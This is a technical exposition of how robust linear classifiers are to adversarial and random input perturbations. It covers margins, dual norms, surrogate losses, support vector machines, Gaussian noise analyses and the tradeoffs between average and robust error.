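# Robustness of linear classifiers: worst-case margins compared with average error

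## Linear classifiers, margins and average error

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. A clinic might use one to predict a disease from a patient's age, blood pressure and temperature. Statisticians have worked with such rules since 1936, when R. A. Fisher recommended a linear rule for telling two populations apart even when the ideal rule is quadratic. Cortes and Vapnik (1995) explain why in *Support-Vector Networks*. With n features, a quadratic rule has n(n + 3)/2 free parameters and a linear rule has only n, so for 100 features the quadratic rule has 5,150 parameters and the linear rule has 100. A small sample does not contain enough data to estimate the quadratic rule's parameters reliably.

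Researchers usually judge a classifier by its average error, the share of new inputs it gets wrong. A classifier with low average error can still fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly, or on data from a slightly different source. Research on robustness studies these failures. Researchers can often compute the effect of such changes exactly for linear classifiers, whereas for more complicated models they have to bound it or search for it. The formulas for linear classifiers all start from a quantity called the margin.

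### Score, margin and distance

An input is a vector x of d real-valued features, and its label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier (w, b) consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per feature, and a number b, called the offset. It gives x the score w·x + b, where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and predicts the sign of that score. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general.

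The margin of a labeled point is its label times its score, y(w·x + b). The prediction is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. A point with margin zero lies on the boundary and counts as an error here.

For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the point x = (1, 0.5) with label y = +1, the score is 3·1 + 4·0.5 = 5, so the margin is also 5. If the label were −1, the score would still be 5, but the margin would be −5.

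The margin is not yet a distance. To get one, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write x as a point x* on the boundary plus a step of signed length r at right angles to it:

x = x* + r w/‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Now take the score of both sides. The point x* contributes zero, and w·w = ‖w‖₂², so w·x + b = r‖w‖₂ and therefore

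r = (w·x + b)/‖w‖₂.

In the example, ‖w‖₂ = 5, so the point is a distance of 1 from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3), and its score is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

Multiplying both w and b by a positive number c doesn't change the sign of any score, so the classifier makes the same predictions. The margin and ‖w‖₂ are both multiplied by c, so the distance doesn't change. The example point has margin 50 with w = (30, 40) and margin 1 with w = (0.6, 0.8), but its distance from the boundary is 1 in both cases. A large margin alone is therefore not evidence that a point is far from the boundary.

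The term "margin" is used inconsistently, which causes some confusion. Bandeira and colleagues call y(w·x + b) the functional margin and often use plain "margin" for the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, while other authors use it for the distance to any single point. Below, "margin" always means label times score. If changes to x are measured in a norm other than the Euclidean one, the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖₂ as the divisor in the distance.

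### Average error and its estimate

Suppose that labeled points (x, y) come from a probability distribution P. The average error of (w, b) is the probability that a point from P has a margin of zero or less:

average error = P[y(w·x + b) ≤ 0].

In practice P is unknown, and the learner has only a training sample of n points drawn independently from P. The natural estimate of the average error is the training error, the fraction of the sample with margin zero or less. This estimate works well for a classifier fixed in advance. If the true average error is 5%, the training error on a sample of 1,000 points will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of it.

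For a classifier chosen to fit that same sample, the fraction tends to be too low. Bandeira and colleagues prove a correction for classifiers with b = 0, weights of length at most B and inputs of length at most R. Fix a target margin γ > 0 in advance. Charge each training point 1 if its margin is zero or less, nothing if its margin is at least γ, and an amount falling linearly from 1 to 0 in between. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every such classifier satisfies

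average error ≤ average charge + 2BR/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The guarantee does not depend on the number of features or the scale of w. It depends on γ and B only through their ratio γ/B, the distance from the boundary at which a classifier with weights of length B reaches margin γ. For R = 1, γ/B = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the two correction terms are about 0.20 and 0.04, so the guarantee is rather loose. Still, it shows that distance from the boundary is relevant to average error even without an adversary.

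### The zero-one loss and its surrogates

The zero-one loss of a point is 1 if its margin is zero or less and 0 otherwise, and its average over the sample is the training error. Gradient methods can't find the w and b that minimize this error directly, because the loss is constant except for a jump at zero margin. A small change to w leaves the error unchanged unless a point crosses the boundary, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

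The remaining option is search, which is feasible in low dimension. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) proves that, for N points in general position in D dimensions, every split of the sample by a hyperplane coincides with a split by a hyperplane through D of the points. A search therefore only has to check each choice of D points. For 1,000 points, there are 499,500 candidates in the plane but about 2.6 × 10²³ in ten dimensions.

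No known algorithm avoids this growth in general. Cortes and Vapnik noted that minimizing the number of training errors is NP-complete, which rules out an efficient algorithm unless P = NP. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) shows that finding a good approximate answer is hard too. It considers samples of yes/no features on which a very simple rule, an "and" of some of the features or their negations, is right for a fraction 1 − ε of the points. Although such a rule is itself a linear classifier, it is NP-hard, for every constant ε > 0, to find any linear classifier that is right on a fraction ½ + ε of the points. Always answering +1 or always answering −1, whichever is right more often, already achieves at least ½.

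Hard cases of this kind depend on specially constructed inputs, but some difficulty remains even with well-behaved inputs, though real data might be easier. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, let the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, set b = 0 and allow arbitrary labels. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an average error within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best achievable, for any c > 0. The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem on which much of modern cryptography rests, takes nearly exponential time to solve. Known algorithms do reach a constant multiple of the best error on Gaussian inputs, so the hardness result applies only to guaranteeing near-optimal error.

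Practical methods instead minimize a surrogate loss, a function of the margin that is easier to minimize. The table lists four common surrogate losses alongside the zero-one loss, where m is the margin.

| Loss | Formula | m = 2 | m = 0.5 | m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
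| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.14 | 0.61 | 2.72 |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, 1 − m)) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are convex, so their averages over a sample are convex functions of w and b. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and standard optimization methods can approach the lowest value. The hinge, exponential and ramp losses never fall below the zero-one loss, so a small average surrogate loss guarantees a small training error. The logistic loss in the table does not quite have this property, since it equals 0.69 at margin zero. *Supervised Classification* (2017) uses the logarithm to base 2, which restores the bound and changes the three values in the table to 0.18, 0.68 and 1.89.

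The guarantee holds in only one direction. A single point with margin −100 has a hinge loss of 101, and to reduce that loss a learner may misclassify several other points that it could have classified correctly. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 result by Diakonikolas and colleagues that quantifies the lost accuracy. Let opt be the lowest average error that any linear classifier with b = 0 attains. Even with Gaussian inputs, minimizing a convex monotone surrogate cannot guarantee an average error below opt times a factor of order √log(1/opt), which grows as opt shrinks. The ramp loss prevents a single point from dominating because it never exceeds 1, but it is not convex. It equals the hinge loss minus max(0, −m), and a difference of two convex functions need not be convex.

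Unlike the zero-one loss, surrogates also depend on the scale of w. The example point has margin 5 and hinge loss 0 under w = (3, 4), but margin 0.5 and hinge loss 0.5 under w = (0.3, 0.4), although the two classifiers make identical predictions. Training with a surrogate therefore sets the length of w as well as its direction, which is why it is so often combined with a penalty on that length.

### Separable data and support vector machines

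A sample is separable if some linear classifier gives every point in it a positive margin. The hardness results above do not apply in this case, because such a classifier can be found efficiently by solving a system of linear inequalities. However, there are infinitely many solutions, all with zero training error. If we add to the example its mirror image, the point (−1, −0.5) with label −1, the classifier w = (3, 4) classifies both points correctly at distance 1 from the boundary. The classifier w = (−1, 2.1) also classifies both correctly, but with a margin of 0.05 and a distance of only about 0.02. Minimizing the logistic loss alone does not determine a solution either. As Bandeira and colleagues point out, scaling up the weights of a separating classifier keeps lowering the loss, so the weights grow without bound.

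The maximum-margin classifier is the separating classifier whose nearest training point is as far from the boundary as possible. Since the scale of w is free, we can choose it so that the nearest point has margin exactly 1. The distance to that point is then 1/‖w‖₂, and maximizing it means minimizing ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i. For the two mirrored points, the solution is w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = 0, which puts both points at distance 1.12, compared with 1 for w = (3, 4). In general, the optimal w is a weighted sum of the training points with margin exactly 1, known as support vectors, and deleting all the other points would not change the classifier. Cortes and Vapnik bound the classifier's expected average error by the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points. They found that this ratio could be as low as 0.03 on real problems.

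The soft-margin support vector machine extends the idea to samples that no hyperplane separates. Cortes and Vapnik gave each point a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which its margin may fall short of 1, and penalized the sum of the slacks raised to some power. With a power close to zero the sum simply counts the points that fall short, and the NP-complete problem returns. They therefore took the power 1, for which an efficient method exists. The smallest slack that a point needs is max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), which is the hinge loss, so the whole problem becomes that of minimizing

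Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖₂²,

where λ > 0 sets the balance between short weights and small violations. Points with margins above 1 have no influence on the solution. Under the logistic loss, by contrast, every point retains some influence, however far it lies from the boundary.

### Moving the points or moving the distribution

All of these methods aim to keep the average error on data from P low. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) describes two ways to change this aim. In one, an adversary may move each point by up to a budget ε before the classifier labels it. A point then counts as an error if it lies within ε of misclassification, and the robust error is the probability of this event. The example point is at distance 1 from the decision boundary, so it is safe against a Euclidean budget of 0.9 but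 not against a budget of 1.

In the other problem, the adversary replaces P with the worst distribution Q within ε of it. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The limit ε applies to the average movement over the whole distribution, so with ε = 0.1 the adversary can leave nine tenths of the data untouched and move the remaining tenth by one unit, which is enough to put points like the one in the example on the boundary. When ε = 0, both problems reduce to minimizing the average error.

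## The worst-case margin, and how chosen perturbations differ from random ones

An adversary who knows the weights of a linear classifier can find the most damaging change to an input, and the margin that remains after it, with a short calculation instead of a search.

### The smallest margin within a budget

Suppose that the adversary replaces x by x + δ, where the size ‖δ‖ of the perturbation is at most ε and the correct label stays the same. The new margin is

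y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w·δ.

The adversary cannot change the original margin y(w·x + b), so it chooses δ to make y w·δ as negative as possible.

The dual norm of w limits how negative it can get. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, define the dual norm ‖w‖_* as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of size at most 1. A perturbation of size ε is ε times a perturbation of size 1, so |w·δ| ≤ ε‖w‖_* for everything within the budget. For the ℓp norms, which measure δ by (Σ|δⱼ|^p)^(1/p), this bound is Hölder's inequality:

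|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries, and the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute entry, are dual to each other. If a perturbation has size at most ε in any of these norms, the margin can't fall below y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of w.

Some perturbation always reaches this value. Under an ℓ2 budget, the adversary steps straight toward the boundary with δ = −yε w/‖w‖₂, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, δ = −yε sign(w). Since w·sign(w) = ‖w‖₁, the margin falls by ε‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ1 budget, the best attack spends everything on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the margin falls by ε times that weight. The bound is thus exact:

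worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_*.

For a correctly classified point, the worst-case margin reaches zero when ε equals the margin divided by ‖w‖_*. This value of ε is the point's distance to misclassification. For a point that is already misclassified, the distance is zero.

The table completes the example with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the point (1, 0.5), which has label +1 and margin 5.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | Boundary point reached | Worst-case margin at ε = 0.5 |
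|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1 | (0.4, −0.3) | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (0.29, −0.21) | 1.5 |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 5/4 | (1, −0.75) | 3 |

The distances aren't directly comparable, because the norms measure size differently. The ℓ∞ step changes both features by 5/7, so its Euclidean length is about 1.01, slightly more than that of the direct ℓ2 step. The worst δ depends on the point only through its label, so the same perturbation is the most damaging one for every point with label +1, and its negative is the most damaging one for every point with label −1.

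On separable data, the formula also gives the linear classifier that tolerates the largest budget without a training error. To avoid errors at budget ε, a classifier needs yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > ε‖w‖_* for every training point i. If we scale w and b so that the smallest margin is 1, this becomes ε < 1/‖w‖_*, so the best classifier is the one with the smallest dual norm among those with margins of at least 1. Faghri and colleagues credit this equivalence to earlier work on robust optimization. The ℓ2 norm gives the maximum-margin classifier of Cortes and Vapnik, but other norms can give different classifiers. For the points (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) with opposite labels, the ℓ2 solution is w = (0.8, 0.4). Against ℓ∞ perturbations, w = (1, 0) is better because both points are then at ℓ∞ distance 1 from the boundary rather than 0.83. Against ℓ1 perturbations, the best choice is w = (2/3, 2/3), which gives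 an ℓ1 distance of 1.5 rather than 1.25.

### Robust error and the band at the boundary

An adversary with budget ε can make a linear classifier mislabel a point exactly when the worst-case margin is zero or less, so

robust error = P[y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖_*] = P[distance to misclassification ≤ ε].

Subtracting the average error leaves

robust error − average error = P[0 < y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖_*].

The worst-case error exceeds the average error by the probability of drawing a correctly classified point that lies within a distance ε of the boundary. Misclassified points within that distance don't add to this gap, because the average error already includes them.

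*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) uses a version of this quantity for general losses: the largest loss the adversary can cause on each example, averaged over the data. The hinge and logistic losses never rise as the margin grows, so for them the largest loss is the loss at the worst-case margin.

How much the band matters depends on where the data lie. Suppose the two classes are equally common and inputs with label y are Gaussian with mean yμ, where ‖μ‖₂ = 2, and variance 1 in every direction. The classifier with w = μ and b = 0 has the lowest average error. Signed distances from its boundary, positive on the correct side, are normal with mean 2 and variance 1, so its average error is Φ(−2) = 2.3%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. With a Euclidean budget of 1, its robust error is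 Φ(−1) = 15.9%, so the correctly classified points in the band make up 13.6% of the data.

A linear classifier can make no errors even when all of the data lie within ε of its boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, constructed images of √d × √d pixels in which one class has a single vertical line and the other a single horizontal line. They then added a small constant a to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtracted it from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier with all weights equal to 1/√d and b = −1 depends only on overall brightness. Its scores are √d·a for one class and −√d·a for the other, so it classifies every image correctly. But ‖w‖₂ = 1, so every image is √d·a from the boundary. With a = 0.1/√d, the average error is zero and the robust error at ε = 0.1 is 100%.

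No error-free linear classifier puts these images at a greater average distance from its boundary. When the classes are equally common, that distance is ½ w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/‖w‖₂, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. It is at most half the distance between the means, which here is again √d·a. A quadratic classifier can achieve a greater average distance. For images of 2 × 2 pixels, Fawzi and colleagues give one that separates the images by the direction of the line, with an average distance of 0.71 whatever the value of a.

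### Several classes, limited ranges and curved scores

A linear classifier for K classes has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class and predicts the class with the highest score w_k·x + b_k. To change a correct prediction y into j, the adversary has to close the gap between two scores. That gap is itself a linear function of x, with weight vector w_y − w_j, so the two-class formula applies to each rival class in turn. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the resulting distance without offsets. With them it is

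min over j ≠ y of [(w_y − w_j)·x + b_y − b_j] / ‖w_y − w_j‖_*.

The runner-up in score need not be the nearest rival. If one class trails by 1 with ‖w_y − w_j‖_* = 1 and another trails by 2 with ‖w_y − w_j‖_* = 4, the first can overtake after a step of 1, but the second can overtake after a step of only 0.5. The norm applies to the difference of the weight vectors. Adding ‖w_y‖_* and ‖w_j‖_* instead would underestimate the distance, because it assumes that one perturbation can lower class y's score and raise class j's as much as possible at once, which is usually impossible.

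When inputs have a limited range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula still gives a lower bound on the margin, because a restricted adversary can do no more than a free one. The true margin can be larger, because the step that attains the bound may leave the permitted range. In the running example, all three boundary points in the table have a negative second feature. If both features must stay between 0 and 1, the only permitted point with score zero is (0, 0), and the distances rise from 1 to 1.12 in ℓ2, from 0.71 to 1 in ℓ∞ and from 1.25 to 1.5 in ℓ1. Hein and Andriushchenko describe efficient algorithms for computing the worst permitted step, with running time that grows only like d log d.

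A score that isn't linear causes a bigger problem. The change in a smooth score f between x and x + δ is the integral of its gradient along the path, multiplied by δ. Hölder's inequality still limits this change, but the gradient now varies from place to place, so we have to use its largest dual norm within some radius R of x. For two classes, the result of Hein and Andriushchenko reduces to

distance ≥ min(R, y f(x) / max ‖∇f‖_*).

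This is only a lower bound. The score may soon stop falling along the direction of the gradient at x, so there may be no single step that attains the bound. When f is linear, its gradient is w everywhere, so the bound is exact.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks mislabel some images after changes too small for a person to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and early explanations attributed them to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

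"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts from the limited precision of features. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes of that size. But an adversary who moves each of d features by ε can change a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, which equals ε·d times the average absolute weight. If that average stays the same as d grows, the effect on the score grows in proportion to d, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

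"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. The sign of each pixel's weight determines which direction of change favors the wrong digit. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in that direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. People can still read such images easily.

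Goodfellow and colleagues then applied the same idea to neural networks, which they suspected of being "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". Their fast gradient sign method shifts each feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient, which would be the worst ℓ∞ step if the loss were linear around x. With ε = 0.25, a network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that networks behave almost linearly.

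The calculation for linear classifiers is correct, but it doesn't show that high dimension makes them fragile. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the original score w·x can also grow in proportion to d, in which case the relative effect of the perturbation stays the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the dimension by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

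I think of this as a valid counterexample with a limited reach, since enlarging an image adds pixels but hardly any information.

If each new feature contributed independently to the score w·x and was as likely to raise it as to lower it, the score would typically grow only like √d, and the adversary's advantage would increase with the dimension d.

Tanay and Griffin also built a high-dimensional problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An adversary therefore has to change every pixel on the right by about 0.5 to reach the boundary. At that point the right half is gray, and a person would no longer be sure of the class either.

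Their own explanation is that the boundary can tilt toward the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose every data point has x₂ = 0. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) then give identical scores on all the data, but ‖w‖₂ is about ten times larger for (1, 10), so every point is about ten times closer to the boundary. In their experiments, a support vector machine with a weak penalty on the length of w overfitted by tilting its boundary and had strong adversarial examples. With a very strong penalty, it approached the rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean.

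Fawzi and colleagues argued that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible to capture what distinguishes the classes, rather than because they are linear. Their experiments only partly support this. On MNIST 4s and 5s, scaled to Euclidean length 1, the average distance to the boundary was 0.08 for a linear support vector machine, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.32 for one with a narrow Gaussian kernel, whose boundary can bend much more freely. On photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the distances were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.06, so flexibility made little difference.

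For neural networks, the evidence against a purely linear explanation is more direct. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and their scores are linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, contrary to what the linear explanation assumes, and that the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) cites findings that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. Linearity may still contribute. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists it among the major causes after controlled experiments, but finds that geometric factors tend to be more direct causes.

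### Random directions

Random perturbations are far less harmful than chosen ones of the same length. Let δ have Euclidean length ε and a uniformly random direction. Rotating the axes so that w lies along the first one gives w·δ = ε‖w‖₂u₁, where u₁ is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates add to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. A random perturbation therefore typically moves the score up or down by about ε‖w‖₂/√d, whereas a chosen one moves it by ε‖w‖₂.

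Fawzi and colleagues turned this √d gap into a theorem. For each point, they took the greatest length at which random steps change the prediction with probability at most η, and averaged it over the data. For η below 1/12, the ratio of this average to the average distance from the boundary lies between

√d/√(2 ln(2/η)) and √d/√(1 − 12η).

The proof bounds the area of a spherical cap. A random step of length L from a point at distance r crosses the boundary only if its component toward the boundary is at least r, which has probability at most 2exp(−r²d/(2L²)). Setting this bound equal to η and solving for L/r gives the lower limit on the ratio. For η = 0.01 and d = 3,072, L/r must lie between 17 and 59.

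The measurements by Fawzi and colleagues agree closely with a simpler estimate. In high dimension u₁ is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so 1% of random steps should succeed when their length is √d/2.33 times the distance to the boundary. That factor is 12 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 24 for the 3,072 values of a small color photograph. For linear support vector machines, they measured lengths of 0.97 for random steps and 0.08 for chosen ones on the digits, a ratio of 12, and 0.94 and 0.04 on the photographs, a ratio of about 24. They had scaled every image to length 1, so the random noise was almost as long as the image itself.

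An adversary can do damage without being free to choose any direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an adversary who can choose the worst perturbation only within a random subspace of dimension k. The projection of w onto such a subspace keeps about √(k/d) of its length, so the smallest step that reaches the boundary is about √(d/k) times the distance to it. If k is 1% of d, the step is only about 10 times that distance. They extended the result to boundaries that curve gently enough. Roughly, a ball with a radius of at least 5d/k times the point's distance from the boundary must be able to touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. The estimates were also accurate for the deep networks they tested.

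With an ℓ∞ budget, the gap between chosen and random perturbations depends on the weights. If each feature moves by +ε or −ε at random, the score typically changes by ε‖w‖₂, compared with ε‖w‖₁ for the chosen signs. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √d when all weights have the same absolute value and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. Random noise is also a poor substitute for chosen perturbations in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced the error to 17.9%.

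### Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise, the comparison is exact in any dimension. If each feature receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the component of the noise along w is also normal with standard deviation σ. A correctly classified point at Euclidean distance r from the boundary is therefore misclassified with probability

Φ(−r/σ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the formula in reverse. If a point fails with probability p under the noise, its distance from the boundary is r = −σΦ⁻¹(p). For a failure rate of 1%, this distance is 2.33σ, regardless of the number of features.

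The typical length of the noise is about σ√d, so it grows with the dimension. With d = 3,072 the noise is about 55σ long but causes an error in only 1% of attempts. A chosen step of 2.33σ, about 24 times shorter, always causes one. For σ = 0.1 the two lengths are 5.54 and 0.23. In three dimensions, noise with the same σ has a typical length of only 0.17, which is shorter than the chosen step.

Even a very low failure rate under noise therefore gives little protection against an adversary. A point that is misclassified in one of a million noise draws lies 4.75σ from the decision boundary, which is less than a tenth of the typical noise length in 3,072 dimensions.

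Ford and colleagues compared neural networks with this prediction on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts for a linear classifier. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted. Individual images can also deviate considerably. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest misclassification as a particular wrong class would be at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search over all classes found another error at 0.024.

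They also used a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to show that a curved boundary cannot keep the typical noisy input farther from an error than a linear boundary with the same error rate in noise. For any classifier that fails with probability p < ½ under the noise, the median distance from a noisy input to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(p), and a linear boundary attains this maximum. The theorem concerns the noisy inputs, so it sets no such limit on the distance from the original image.

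### Tolerating a fraction of the perturbations

If most perturbations in a ball are harmless, a worst-case criterion may seem too strict. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed to ignore a small fraction of them. Their definition, called probabilistic robustness, requires a probability distribution over the perturbations within the budget and a tolerance ρ. A point counts as an error only if a random perturbation makes it misclassified with probability greater than ρ:

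probabilistic robust error = P over (x, y) [ P over δ [x + δ is misclassified] > ρ ].

Suppose a linear classifier faces uniform perturbations in a Euclidean ball of radius ε, and a point counts as an error when more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations are misclassified. Let v_ρ be the distance from the center of the ball to a plane that cuts off a fraction ρ of its volume. For ρ below ½, a point counts as an error exactly when it is itself misclassified or closer than v_ρ to the boundary. Tolerating a fraction ρ thus has the same effect as reducing the perturbation budget from ε to v_ρ, which equals ε at ρ = 0 and zero at ρ = ½. In 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 0.01, v_ρ is about 0.042ε.

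Robey and colleagues proved that, for the Gaussian data described above with means ±μ and ε < ‖μ‖₂, the lowest probabilistic robust error of a linear classifier exceeds the lowest average error by an amount of order 1/√d for any fixed ρ > 0. At ρ = 0, the gap doesn't shrink as the dimension d grows. With ‖μ‖₂ = 2, equally common classes and ε = 1, the average error is 2.3% and the robust error is 15.9%, while the probabilistic robust error at ρ = 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions is about 2.5%.

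In this balanced case, the same classifier, w = μ and b = 0, minimizes all three errors, so relaxing the criterion lowers the measured error without changing any prediction. With unequal classes, the best classifiers differ. If only 10% of the inputs have label +1, the classifier with the lowest robust error has an average error of about 1.9%, compared with 1.2% for the best possible classifier. Allowing errors on 1% of the perturbations removes nearly all of that difference.

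The result also depends on the Euclidean budget staying fixed as d grows. With uniform noise of up to ε on each feature, the score has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3, which doesn't shrink relative to ‖w‖₂ as d grows.

Robey and colleagues also trained neural networks to be probabilistically robust by minimizing the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they obtained the following accuracies.

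| Training method | Unperturbed images | At least 99% of random perturbations | Chosen perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method achieves its stated goal and loses little ordinary accuracy, but it does not protect against an adversary who can choose the perturbation. It suits applications where disturbances, such as sensor noise, are random.

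Robey and colleagues also claimed that allowing a tolerance reduces the training data needed. For any ρ₀ between 0 and ½, they constructed a class of classifiers for which worst-case robust learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), whereas a constant number suffices for any tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. These classifiers are specially designed, so the result doesn't show that linear classifiers on Gaussian data would need fewer examples.

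The saving also does not hold for every class. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) studied proper learning, in which the learner must return a classifier from the given class. Without perturbations, this is possible whenever the class has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For every ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, they constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the probabilistic criterion, however large the sample.

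Their construction places many separate balls in the input space and gives every classifier in the class an error region that fills exactly a fraction ρ of each ball, which is just within the tolerance. Each classifier also has tiny additional error regions in its own selection of balls, which put those balls over the tolerance. The selections can form every possible pattern, although the classifiers differ only on tiny regions that a sample may never hit. The construction depends on the loss jumping suddenly at ρ. Raman and colleagues show that if the loss instead changes gradually with the fraction of harmful perturbations, minimizing its average over the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension.

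Linear classifiers avoid the difficulty even with the jump, at least when perturbations are uniform in a Euclidean ball and ρ is below ½. In that case, the probabilistic criterion is the same as the worst-case criterion with budget v_ρ. Worst-case perturbations do not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, according to a result by Cullina and colleagues that Yin and colleagues cite.

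## When minimizing average error and minimizing robust error conflict

Minimizing average error conflicts with minimizing robust error when the classifier with the lowest average error has a higher robust error than some other classifier. A classifier's robust error is never lower than its average error, but this alone doesn't create a conflict, because one classifier could still minimize both. Limited data can also create a conflict, so we assume that the distribution P is known exactly to exclude that effect.

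### The robust error on two Gaussian classes

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) derived formulas for the minimizers of average error and robust error in the Gaussian model used above, with class means ±μ and variance 1 in every direction. A fraction π of all inputs have label +1.

Scale w so that ‖w‖₂ = 1. For a point with label y, the margin is w·(yx) + yb. The vector yx has mean μ whatever the label, so w·(yx) is normal with mean w·μ and variance 1. The adversary subtracts ε‖w‖_* from the margin. A point with label +1 therefore counts as a robust error with probability Φ(ε‖w‖_* − w·μ − b). For label −1 the sign of b changes. Together,

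robust error = π Φ(−c − b) + (1 − π) Φ(−c + b), where c = w·μ − ε‖w‖_*.

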